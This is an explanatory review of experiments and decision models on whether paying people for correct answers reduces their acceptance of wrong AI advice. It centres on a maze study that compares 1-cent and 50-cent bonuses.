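# Paying for accuracy and the acceptance of wrong algorithmic advice

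## What counts as accepting wrong advice, and what kinds of pay have been tested?

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation from a computer system, a simple formula or an AI model. People can follow or reject it, and they sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people accept fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earns them more money.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested participants on mazes. Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, only one of which could be reached, and "the AI" suggested an answer. In a trial with wrong advice, it might suggest exit C even though a wall blocked the route there. The participant could trace the paths, which took a while on the larger mazes, or accept the suggestion and move on. In one version of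 the experiment, a correct final answer earned a bonus.

The participant who clicks C has accepted wrong advice. Researchers call this overreliance and usually report it as the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows. Someone who picks a different exit has overridden the advice. Rejecting correct advice is called underreliance.

Automation bias is an older term for the tendency to act on an automated aid's output without adequately checking it against other available information. It describes how a person reached an answer, whereas overreliance depends only on the final answer. A participant who traces the maze carefully but takes a wrong turn and finishes at exit C has overrelied without showing automation bias. One who always clicks the suggestion without checking it shows the bias, but does not add to the overreliance figure on a maze where the suggestion is correct. Shaw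 and Nave, who proposed a "Tri-System Theory" of cognition in 2026, use a broader term, cognitive surrender, for letting an AI's answer replace one's own reasoning. They add that this is not inherently irrational, since the AI may well be the better judge.

The effort-based explanation is that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. Economists would measure that effort as an effort cost, the amount of money the time and thought are worth to the person. Someone may know that the AI errs and still not check its advice, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a formal model that this can be rational even for a person with accurate beliefs.

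The belief-based explanation is that people accept wrong advice because they think the algorithm is more likely to be right than they are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, lists belief in the system's superiority as one cause of overreliance. A larger bonus gives people with this belief no new reason to doubt the algorithm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people may need information if they have a false belief about the AI's accuracy, and better incentives if they lack the motivation to process what is on the screen.

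### When the advice arrives

The maze trial has a concurrent design, meaning the advice is on the screen from the start. In a sequential design, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, because one party recommends and the other decides. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a sequential design with hotel reviews. Participants read a review, judged whether it was genuine or written to deceive, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's verdict on a second page and gave a final judgment, with their first answer already filled in.

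Of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 used a concurrent one, with at least two using both. Their selection probably favours the sequential design, because they included only papers that measure whether reliance was appropriate, and several of those measures require participants to answer once before they see the advice.

The choice of design matters for any test of pay. With concurrent advice, an experimenter cannot tell whether a participant who chose exit C followed the AI or reached that answer alone. Asking for an answer before showing the advice removes that doubt, but the participant has then already done much of the work that, according to the effort-based explanation, people would rather avoid. A bonus therefore has less shirking to prevent. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data Guo and colleagues reanalysed, used both designs. One group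 saw a defendant's profile together with the AI's recommendation and assessed the risk of re-arrest. The other group assessed the risk first and could revise their assessment after seeing the recommendation.

In some experiments, participants choose whether to ask for advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In most of their experiments participants could request an AI's answer, and in one it appeared automatically. Participants could also suspend judgment by leaving the field blank or writing "I don't know". When people choose whether to ask, a bonus can change both how often they ask and how often they follow the advice. Shaw and Nave, who also gave participants a choice, calculate the share of advice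 followed only from trials in which the participant consulted the AI. A bonus that only discouraged people from asking would leave that share unchanged, or shift it by changing who asks.

### Measuring reliance

If a participant agrees with the AI on four of the five mazes where it is wrong, overreliance is 80%. The override rate is the remaining 20% if everyone must answer, but the two rates no longer add up to 100% when people can decline. A person who overrides the AI can still be wrong, for example by rejecting the wrong exit C and choosing exit D, which is also wrong.

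Numerical estimates allow a finer measure. Weight of advice is the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance between a first guess and the advice that a person moves. Someone who first guesses that a photograph shows 200 people, then reads an algorithm's estimate of 300 and settles on 250, has a weight of advice of 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. If the first guess equals the advice, the fraction is undefined and researchers drop the case. For choices among fixed answers, the equivalent measure is the switch fraction, which is the share of cases in which the person changed to the advised answer, out of those where their first answer differed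 from it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats both as descriptions of how far people rely on advice, which is separate from whether they were right to rely on it.

For that, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and Haduong and Smith both adopt a pair of measures from Schemmer and colleagues:

- **Correct switching** (relative AI reliance, or RAIR, in the literature) applies when the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of such cases in which the person switched to the advice.
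- **Correct holding firm** (relative self-reliance, or RSR) applies when the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of such cases in which the person kept the first answer.

Both measures leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agreed, because agreement doesn't clearly show reliance. This can change the results substantially. For example, suppose a participant receives ten wrong recommendations in a task with two options. She first answers six correctly and makes the same error as the AI on the other four, which she leaves unchanged. She then keeps three of her six correct answers and switches to the AI's answer on the other three. Her correct holding firm is 3 out of 6, or 50%, but her overreliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, because it also counts the four shared errors.

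If a bonus only makes her work harder before the advice appears, she might get eight first answers right and again give up half of them. Overreliance would fall from 70% to 60%, but correct holding firm would stay at 50%, because the bonus made her better at the task without changing how she treats the advice.

### How much agreement comes from guessing

Participants can agree with wrong advice by chance. When the AI is wrong in a task with two options, a participant who ignores it and guesses at random still picks its answer half the time, so the experimenter records 50% overreliance when there was none. With four options the rate falls to 25%, and with *k* options it is 1/*k*. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task with four exits partly for this reason.

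Guessing also inflates measured overreliance when some of the reliance is real. Suppose participants follow the AI blindly in 40% of cases and guess in the rest. With two options, measured overreliance is 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, or 70%. With four options, it is 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. Because the same behaviour can produce rates 15 points apart, overreliance rates from different tasks cannot be compared directly.

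Open-ended questions reduce the agreement with wrong advice that comes from random guessing, since few people will hit on the AI's exact error by luck. But people may still often make the same error on their own. Shaw and Nave used short puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have an intuitive but wrong answer, and their AI gave that answer on the faulty trials. Anyone who would have given it unaided looks as if they followed the AI. A comparison with people who solve the same puzzles without the AI corrects for this, and Shaw and Nave included one.

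### A wrong outcome and a wrong decision

Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still have been the right decision at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, she should take the AI's, even if it later proves to be one of the rare errors. The usual way of scoring, which the paper calls outcome-graded reliance, counts following advice as appropriate if the advice turned out to be correct. The paper recommends strategy-graded reliance instead, which counts it as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

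Its other example is two loan applications with identical features, for which the AI gives the same forecast. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If the lender's decisions are scored by outcome, the lender should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, though nothing distinguished the two cases at the time.

Experimenters can limit this problem through the choice of task. Vasconcelos and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies, so that blind deference had no obvious advantage. They did not tell participants this figure, but participants could get some idea of it from a training phase with feedback, in which the AI got two of ten mazes wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which their AI was almost always wrong. They argue that following it therefore cannot count as sensible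 delegation to a reliable tool. That is true in hindsight, but a participant who had met mostly dependable assistants elsewhere could reasonably have expected this one to know about films. Given that mistaken belief, following the AI may have been a sensible decision.

The share of wrong advice a person follows is also a poor measure of success unless it is considered together with the share of correct advice she follows. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases with two options each and is right on 80. A person who follows the advice 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, gets 72 answers right by following it and 2 by overriding it, for a total of 74. A bonus then makes her suspicious, and she follows only 70% of the advice, again regardless of whether it is right. Her overreliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, falls from 90% to 70%, but her correct answers also fall to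 62, with 56 from following and 6 from overriding. She lacks discrimination, the ability to follow advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

Guo and colleagues measure the two failings separately, as lost pay. They first calculate what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. They then calculate what the ideal decision-maker would earn if required to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference between these two sums is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little overall. The difference between the second sum and what the real person earned is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

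### Kinds of pay

An accuracy incentive is pay that depends on whether the final decision is correct. The stakes are the difference in pay between a correct and an incorrect decision.

| Type of pay | Rule | Cost of one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | A fixed sum, whatever the answers | Nothing |
| Bonus per correct answer | A small sum for each correct answer | The bonus for that answer |
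| Penalty per error | A deduction for each wrong answer, often alongside a bonus for correct ones | The deduction, plus any bonus missed |
| Bonus framed as something to lose | A bonus announced in advance, which shrinks with each error | The amount deducted |
| Lottery | Correct answers bring a chance of a prize | Part of the chance of winning |
| Tournament | Only the most accurate participants win a prize | Depends on how others score |
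| Payment for answering independently | Extra pay for a correct answer given without accepting the advice | The extra pay, plus any ordinary bonus |

Most of the payments are small. Holstein and colleagues paid one group £0.06 for each image it classified correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues paid $0.10 for a correct answer, deducted $0.10 for a wrong one and left earnings unchanged for "I don't know", so a correct answer was worth $0.20 more than a wrong one.

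Haduong and Smith promised one group a flat $5 for the task, apart from a bonus on a separate survey. The other group had the same base pay plus a bonus that shrank with each error. On half of the sixteen reviews, each error took $0.80 from a possible $2, and on the other half, $0.10 from a possible $1. Deducting for errors is arithmetically close to paying a bonus for each correct answer, except that three errors at $0.80 use up the whole $2, so a fourth costs nothing. Haduong and Smith preferred deductions because of loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size.

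Paying people to answer independently rewards how they reach an answer as well as whether it is correct. In one version, Holstein and colleagues cut the ordinary reward to £0.03 and added another £0.03 if the participant chose to solve the image alone and got it right, even if the answer matched the AI's. A participant who accepted correct advice therefore earned £0.03 less than one who reached the same answer alone.

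## Why should money matter, and when should it not?

A bonus for correct answers can reduce overreliance only if it makes the benefit of thinking outweigh the effort. Holstein and colleagues describe this trade-off in a short model, which builds on one that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues proposed in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). Bansal and colleagues wanted to train AI systems that work well with people, so they needed an assumption about when people take advice. In their model, a person who sees a recommendation either accepts it or ignores it and solves the case herself. Holstein and colleagues used the same choice to ask when a sensible person would accept advice that is worse than her own judgment.

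### Accept or solve

The model has five quantities:

- γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost of solving the case, in the same currency. Accepting takes no effort.
- P_AI is the chance that the advice is correct.
- P_H is the chance that the person is correct if she solves the case herself.

Someone who accepts the advice earns γ if it is right and loses β if it is wrong. Someone who solves the case faces the same reward and penalty with her own chance of being right, and pays λ either way. On average they receive:

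accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Multiplying out the brackets gives P_AI × (γ + β) − β for accepting and P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ for solving. The −β appears in both and cancels, so accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ

Dividing both sides by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

The stakes are γ + β, and the fraction λ ÷ (γ + β) is the most accuracy a person will give up to avoid the work. If the effort cost λ is 5 cents and the stakes are 50 cents, the fraction is 0.10, so she accepts advice that is up to ten percentage points less reliable than her own answer. If the stakes rise to $5, the work is just as tiresome but each percentage point of accuracy is worth ten times as much, so the fraction falls to 0.01, or one percentage point.

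Bansal and colleagues set the reward to 1, which makes their threshold P_H − λ ÷ (1 + β). In one of their examples, the person never makes a mistake (P_H = 1), solving costs her half a unit (λ = 0.5) and the penalty is one unit (β = 1). Her threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so even she does best to accept any advice with at least a 75% chance of being correct.

Now suppose solving a case costs a person 5 cents of effort, she is right 80% of the time on her own, and the advice is right 70% of the time. There is no penalty. The table shows her average earnings per case minus the effort cost. The last column shows what she would expect to earn by accepting the advice if she believed it was right 90% of the time.

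| Reward | Lowest P_AI she accepts | Solve | Accept, P_AI = 0.70 | Accept, believed P_AI = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.30 | $0.03 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| $0.50 | 0.70 | $0.35 | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| $1.00 | 0.75 | $0.75 | $0.70 | $0.90 |
| $10.00 | 0.795 | $7.95 | $7.00 | $9.00 |

If she knows that the advice is right 70% of the time, she accepts it when the reward is 10 cents and solves the case herself when the reward is a dollar. She is indifferent at 50 cents, which is the effort cost divided by the gap between her accuracy and the AI's (5 cents ÷ 0.10). A narrower gap requires a larger reward, so if the advice were right 79% of the time, she would solve the case herself only for more than $5.

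If she believes that the advice is right 90% of the time, she accepts it at any reward, because her threshold for accepting rises with the stakes but never goes above 0.80, her own accuracy. If the advice is in fact right only 70% of the time, accepting it costs her 5 cents a case at a reward of $1 and 95 cents at $10. The larger loss doesn't change her choice because, by her own estimate, the advantage of accepting grows with the stakes.

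This last case departs from the original model. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person takes the AI's stated confidence as the true chance that it is right, and Holstein and colleagues assume that this confidence is accurate, so the person knows P_AI. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants saw no such figure and had to rely on their beliefs about the AI and themselves. If the rule uses these beliefs instead of known probabilities, it covers the belief-based explanation as well as the effort-based one. Beliefs about oneself then matter as much as beliefs about the AI, so a person who underrates her own accuracy by ten points will accept the same advice as one who overrates the AI's by ten points.

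The rule is all or nothing for one person and one case, but experiments report averages over many people. Participants differ in their beliefs and in how much they mind the effort, so they switch at different bonuses. Raising the bonus from 10 cents to a dollar changes the behaviour only of people who switch somewhere between those amounts. It has no effect on those who were already solving the cases at 10 cents, or on those who would need $5.

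### Is it a mistake to accept?

Holstein and colleagues call the effect of effort a structural misalignment and note that it vanishes only when λ is zero. That is correct, but with an effort cost of 5 cents and stakes of $10, the effect is half a percentage point of accuracy, which hardly any experiment could detect. Whether it is a misalignment also depends on whose interests count. A person who accepts the advice at a reward of 10 cents is better off, with 7 cents instead of 3. An employer who wants accurate decisions and does not bear the effort would rather she solved the case.

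Holstein and colleagues accept that people may reasonably give up a little accuracy to save effort in low-stakes work. They are more worried about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads and time pressure keep the effort cost high. They propose adding a bonus for solving a case independently, large enough to cancel λ.

The model also treats λ as fixed while the stakes rise, which does not hold in their own experiment. Participants had five minutes for 30 images, so time spent on one image left less for the others. When they planned the payments, Holstein and colleagues assumed that solving an image alone takes 20 seconds and that people and the AI are each right half the time. Someone who solves every image then finishes 15 and gets 7.5 right on average, while someone who accepts all the advice finishes all 30 and gets 15 right. At the basic rate of £0.06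 per correct answer, the first earns £0.45 and the second £0.90. Doubling the rate doubles both amounts, so accepting still pays twice as much. When the cost of thinking consists of lost earnings, a higher rate of pay raises that cost in proportion and leaves the incentive to think unchanged. A bonus is therefore more likely to work when participants can take as long as they like.

Holstein and colleagues list further simplifications in the model. It leaves out cognitive biases and attitudes to risk, and it adds up rewards, penalties and effort as if an extra cent always had the same value. It also treats a 50-cent reward with a 50-cent penalty as equivalent to a one-dollar reward, since the stakes are a dollar in both cases. Loss aversion would lead people to respond to the two differently.

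### Checking the advice

A person who has seen a recommendation has a third option, which is to check it without solving the case from scratch. Neither Holstein and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues include this option. The extension below is not theirs, but it uses the same elements.

Let q be the chance, as the person sees it, that the advice is wrong. Let c be the chance that, if the advice is wrong, checking leads her to the right answer. For now, suppose that checking never talks her out of correct advice, and let λ stand for the effort cost of checking. If she accepts without checking, she expects to be right with probability 1 − q. If she checks, she also corrects a share c of the errors, and expects to be right with probability 1 − q + q × c. The improvement is q × c, so checking pays when

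q × c × stakes > λ

The break-even stake, above which checking pays, is λ ÷ (q × c). The next table gives it for c = 0.8.

| Effort cost of checking | She thinks half the advice is wrong (q = 0.5) | One in five (q = 0.2) | One in fifty (q = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 2.5 cents | about 6 cents | about 63 cents |
| 5 cents | 12.5 cents | about 31 cents | about $3.13 |
| 50 cents | $1.25 | about $3.13 | $31.25 |

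For someone whose effort cost is 5 cents and who expects one recommendation in five to be wrong, checking is worthwhile at any stake above 31 cents. If she expects one in fifty to be wrong, the stake has to exceed $3.13. A tenfold fall in suspicion raises the break-even stake as much as a tenfold rise in the effort cost. Two people in the table have a break-even stake of $3.13. One finds checking easy and nearly always trusts the AI, while the other has a realistic suspicion of it but finds checking very tiresome. A bonus of one dollar would not lead either of them to check, and an experimenter who looked only at their answers could not tell them apart.

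The chance of catching an error, c, matters in the same way. If a person could not find the right answer however long she looked, c is zero and no bonus makes checking worthwhile. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance pay improved the quality of online workers' work only on tasks where effort makes a difference.

The option to check advice also changes what the model predicts for people who think the AI is more accurate than they are. The person in the earlier example believed that the advice was right 90% of the time and she was right 80% of the time, so no reward could induce her to solve the case herself. Suppose she can check the advice for the same 5 cents and would catch 80% of its errors. She would then be right 98% of the time. At a reward of one dollar, she expects 90 cents from accepting, 75 cents from solving and 93 cents from checking. Checking is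 her best option at any reward above about 63 cents. Believing that the AI is more accurate therefore makes her unresponsive to bonuses only if she has nothing to gain by checking.

She might have nothing to gain from checking if it can lead her to reject correct advice. Suppose this happens in one out of ten cases where the advice is right. With q at 0.1 and c at 0.8, checking corrects errors in 8% of all cases and introduces them in 9%. Checking therefore makes her less accurate, and higher stakes give her more reason to leave the advice alone. How often she rejects correct advice depends on the task. In a maze with the AI's route drawn on it, she can see whether the line crosses a wall, so she will rarely reject a valid route. When she has to judge whether a hotel review is genuine, checking can easily mislead her.

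Someone who solves a case alone is in effect checking the advice without looking at it. If her chance of being right, P_H, is the same whether or not the AI is right, she corrects wrong advice with probability P_H and replaces correct advice with a wrong answer with probability 1 − P_H. Her net gain in accuracy is then P_H − P_AI, and comparing this gain times the stakes with λ gives the rule of Holstein and colleagues. Accept-or-solve is therefore the special case in which looking at the advice does not help her judge it.

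### The cost-benefit account

Vasconcelos and colleagues make a similar argument in words. They suggest that people choose between engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by verifying the AI's suggestion, and relying on the AI. Each strategy has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as money or professional accomplishment. In their account, people subconsciously weigh these and adopt the strategy with the higher value to them. The account predicts that overreliance falls as the reward for a correct answer rises.

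Vasconcelos and colleagues offer their account as an alternative to the view that overreliance is more or less built into human thinking, because people anchor on whatever the AI suggests or take mental shortcuts that they seldom override. They argue that people do not always rely on automated suggestions. For example, people rarely choose a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. If overreliance depends on what is at stake, it is better described as a strategy than as a fixed bias.

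Most of their experiments varied the effort required rather than the pay. Without explanations, participants overrelied more on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on mazes of 10 by 10. In some conditions the AI highlighted its proposed route, which made its suggestion easier to check. The highlighting reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on the two smaller sizes. A route written in words ("left, up, right") takes more work to follow, and participants who received one overrelied more than those who saw the highlighted route. In an exploratory study, the highlighting turned blue wherever the AI's route had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 participants followed any of the wrong advice.

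These results fit the effort-based explanation, but the changes to the mazes altered more than effort. A larger maze takes longer to solve and also gives a person better reason to doubt her own answer. In the accept-or-solve model, λ goes up and P_H goes down, and both make her more likely to accept the advice. The blue line makes checking almost effortless, but it also reveals that the advice is wrong, which changes q. The comparison between highlighted and written routes is cleaner because both contain the same information, but highlighting probably makes a person more likely to catch an error as well as reducing the effort.

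Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to measure how much participants would pay for help. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The offer for the maze with an explanation rose or fell after each choice until it approached the point where the participant would be indifferent. On the medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth 10 cents, participants gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for a written one, or a little under 2 cents a maze. This amount may include the value of a better chance at the bonus as well as the effort saved, so it is not a pure measure of λ. Still, it suggests that the effort in such tasks is worth a matter of cents to participants, and that the 5 cents in the examples above is a reasonable order of magnitude.

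This measurement matters because the theory is otherwise very flexible. Other researchers had reduced overreliance with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait to see an AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these work by making it harder to rely on the AI. Where explanations had failed to help in earlier research, they suggest that the task was too easy or the explanation too complicated. Both readings are plausible, but if researchers can decide after the fact how hard something was, the theory will fit almost any result. Asking people to trade money for effort provides a separate estimate of how much the effort matters to them, which could conflict with the theory.

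Beliefs about the AI play little part in the account. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that trust affects reliance, and they designed their experiments to limit its influence. They gave the AI no human features, called its answers "suggestions", emphasised that participants could reject them, and gave no feedback during the main task. But the AI's errors in training gave participants reason to put q well above zero, where a modest bonus is most likely to work. A positive result under those conditions would not carry over to people who think the AI is almost never wrong.

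### When people can choose how hard to think

In the models so far, a person either makes a fixed effort or makes none. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, let the person choose how much attention to give. She has to say yes or no to a case that is either good or bad, such as a loan application. She starts with a belief about how likely the case is to be good, and can then use mental effort to get more information. The effort required depends on how much uncertainty the information removes, measured by entropy, which is zero when she is certain and highest when she thinks the odds are even. Economists call this kind of model rational inattention.

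Boyacı and colleagues show that she makes no effort at all if her belief is already close enough to certainty. She thinks only if she puts the chance that the case is good between these two limits:

lower limit = 1 ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

upper limit = e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Here λ is the price of a unit of information when a correct decision is worth 1, so 1/λ is the stakes divided by that price. When the stakes equal the price, she thinks if her belief lies between 27% and 73%. The range widens to between 12% and 88% when the stakes are twice the price, and to between 5% and 95% when they are three times the price. Higher pay therefore makes her scrutinize more cases, starting with those she is least sure about. It also makes her think harder about the cases inside the range. She continues until her belief reaches either end of the range, so she is right about these cases 88% of the time when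 the stakes are twice the price and 95% when they are three times the price.

A firm belief is less of an obstacle here than in the checking model. Someone who is 80% sure begins to think when the stakes reach about 1.4 times the price of information, and someone who is 98% sure begins at about 3.9 times. That is a nearly threefold increase, whereas the same difference in belief raised the break-even stake tenfold in the checking model. A person who can take a quick glance needs less reason to look than one who must do a full check. Real tasks fall somewhere between the two. A quick look at a photograph may be enough to show that the AI has named the wrong animal, but checking half a route through a maze reveals little unless that half hits a wall.

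The model also shows that advice can make a person think more or think less. Suppose the stakes are twice the price of information and a lender believes 10% of applications are good. This is below her lower limit of 12%, so she rejects them all unread. A machine now screens the applications. In the basic version of the model, its negative verdicts are always right, so an application that passes is more likely to be good than before. If passing raises the chance to 50%, she reads the applications that pass. If it raises the chance to 90%, which is above her upper limit, she approves them unread.

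In the 90% case, she goes from approving no bad applications to approving bad ones in about 1% of all cases, each time by following wrong advice. Yet her share of correct decisions rises from 90% to about 99%. Boyacı and colleagues prove that in their model machine input never lowers overall accuracy, though it can raise the rate of wrong approvals. A careful person with limited attention would therefore accept some wrong advice. If the stakes rose to three times the price of information, her upper limit would move to 95% and she would begin to read these applications too.

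### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows what should happen when only the pay for correct answers rises. The belief-based column describes people who think the AI is more likely to be right than they are and don't expect to catch any of its errors. The last column describes people who somewhat doubt the AI but underestimate how often it errs, and who also dislike the work of checking.

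| Outcome | Effort-based explanation | Belief-based explanation | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Falls | Stays the same | Falls only once the stakes pass a high break-even point |
| Acceptance of right advice | Stays about the same if people check, falls somewhat if they solve alone | Stays the same or rises | Little change below the break-even point, then as for effort |
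| Decision time | Rises | Little change | Rises only above the break-even point |
| Confidence in the final answer | Rises for people who begin to check | Already high, little change | Already high, rises very slightly |

Under the belief-based explanation, a bonus for accuracy can increase acceptance of right advice if people like deciding for themselves. Someone who thinks the AI is better may still prefer her own answer when little depends on it. When more money is at stake, she expects to lose more by using her own answer, so she may accept the AI's instead. The bonus would then also increase her acceptance of wrong advice, since she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong.

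The prediction about confidence comes from the checking model. Suppose a person thinks the advice has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that she has an 80% chance of catching an error if she checks. She then expects to be right 80% of the time if she accepts the advice and 96% if she checks it, a difference an experimenter could detect. If she thinks the advice has only a 2% chance of being wrong, the figures are 98% and 99.6%, and the difference would be too small to detect given the ordinary variation in how people use a rating scale. Decision time is a more sensitive measure, but people can spend longer on a case and still be just as convinced by the wrong answer.

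If a bonus has no effect on acceptance of wrong advice, participants may hold a mistaken view of the AI, but other explanations don't require one. The bonus may be too small to justify the extra effort, or participants may be unable to spot the errors however hard they try. They may also have been doing their best already, either because they enjoy the task or because the experiment made them answer once before they saw the advice. A time limit could also have made careful thought harder, offsetting the effect of the bonus.

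A positive effect does not rule out mistaken beliefs either. Suppose a person thinks the AI errs in one case out of fifty when it really errs in one out of five, and her effort cost is 5 cents. She ignores a bonus of $1 but checks at $4, so an experiment comparing those amounts would record a fall in overreliance. With an accurate belief, she would have checked at any stake above 31 cents, so telling her the AI's true error rate would have got her to check without the extra money. Overreliance can also fall because a bonus makes people suspicious of all advice or improves their first answers. A fall in overreliance is therefore evidence that pay changed behaviour, but its size depends on λ ÷ (q × c), and an experiment that varies only pay cannot separate these three quantities.

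## Do bonuses for correct answers reduce acceptance of wrong advice?

The most direct test of the effort-based explanation is to raise the pay for correct answers, change nothing else, and count how often people follow wrong advice. Experiments that come close to this have had mixed results. In a maze task, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more. Bonuses had no measurable effect on how often people accepted wrong advice when they checked emissions figures from company reports or judged whether AI-written sentences were true. In an experiment with short puzzles, people who could earn a bonus overrode wrong advice twice as often, but they also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

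### One cent or fifty cents a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied pay in the fourth of their five maze experiments. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and gave them all the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Everyone did one block of mazes for $0.01 per correct answer and another for $0.50, in random order.

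The paper's description implies that each block had eight mazes and that the advice was wrong on four of the sixteen. A participant who got every maze right would therefore have earned a bonus of 8 cents in one block and $4 in the other. The standard fee in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, so the larger bonus would have doubled it.

Participants received no feedback on these mazes, so their beliefs about the AI's accuracy probably changed little between the blocks. Comparing the blocks therefore isolates the effect of pay fairly well.

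People followed wrong advice less often with a 50-cent bonus for correct answers than with a 1-cent bonus. The estimated difference is 0.93 and, given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference is between 0.41 and 1.46 (the 95% credible interval).

The paper does not name the unit of this estimate, but it is almost certainly log-odds. It cannot be percentage points, because two percentages cannot differ by more than 100, and some intervals for the same kind of comparison in the third maze experiment run past 150. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are the chance of following wrong advice divided by the chance of not following it. They have no upper or lower limit. One group in the third experiment never followed wrong advice, which would explain why comparisons with it gave such large numbers.

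On this reading, the odds of following wrong advice were about 2.5 times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents (e^0.93, interval 1.5 to 4.3). The difference in percentage points depends on how often people followed wrong advice to begin with. Vasconcelos and colleagues chart the raw rates but don't give the numbers, so the next table converts the estimate for three possible starting rates. It also converts their estimate for the effect of highlighting the AI's route in the same experiment, which was 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36).

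| Overreliance at the start | After raising the bonus from $0.01 to $0.50 | After highlighting the AI's route |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 28% | 8% |
| 70% | 48% | 16% |

These figures describe a typical participant on a typical maze. The average across all participants would change somewhat less, because some people almost always follow the advice and others almost never do.

Highlighting the route thus appears to have reduced overreliance much more than a fiftyfold increase in the bonus. The comparison is rough because each participant was offered both bonuses but saw only one of the displays. In the first experiment, the estimate for highlighting on mazes of this size was only 1.74, with an interval from 0.89 to 2.76 that overlaps the interval for the bonus.

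Under the checking model, highlighting should have a larger effect than the bonus. Suppose a participant thinks that one suggestion in five is wrong and that she would catch 80% of the errors by checking. At 50 cents a maze, checking would earn her an average of 8 cents. The fee of $4 for 20 minutes values her time at 20 cents a minute, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 24 seconds. Many people probably need longer than that to trace a path through 2,500 squares, so even the larger bonus is too small for them. A highlighted route may take only a few seconds to check.

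### Two rates of pay for the same person

Each participant in the maze experiment worked at both rates. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge gains against a reference point, and 50 cents looks generous next to 1 cent. The contrast made the bonus hard to overlook and gave the experiment a better chance of detecting an effect. The design also makes the result harder to apply to a workplace where everyone earns one rate.

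The gap between the blocks may have arisen because participants worked harder than usual for 50 cents, or because they decided that a 1-cent maze was not worth their attention. A group paid only the flat fee would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

Participants could also have moved their effort from one block to the other. Suppose someone is willing to check eight of the sixteen mazes. She would spread her checks over the whole session if every maze paid 25 cents, but if she knows both rates in advance, she can accept every suggestion in the 1-cent block and check every one in the 50-cent block. Her overreliance then differs sharply between the blocks, even though she still checks eight mazes in total. An employer who raised the bonus for all sixteen mazes would gain nothing from this shift.

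Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypothesis and plan in advance. They disclose one departure: the preregistration did not specify a blocked design. This has little bearing on whether pay had an effect, since the hypothesis stayed the same and the random order of the blocks evens out practice and fatigue across participants. But it could change the size of the effect, because a long run of mazes at one rate gives people time to settle into a careful or careless routine, which would be harder if the rate changed from maze to maze.

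The experiment also included few decisions with wrong advice. If the four mazes with wrong advice were split evenly between the blocks, each participant faced only two wrong suggestions at each rate, which makes 228 decisions per rate across all participants. This small number helps explain why the interval is so wide.

The published results also do not show how the bonus affected acceptance of correct advice, so they cannot rule out that it made people suspicious of every suggestion. That is less likely in a maze task than in most others, because people who check a valid route will rarely reject it.

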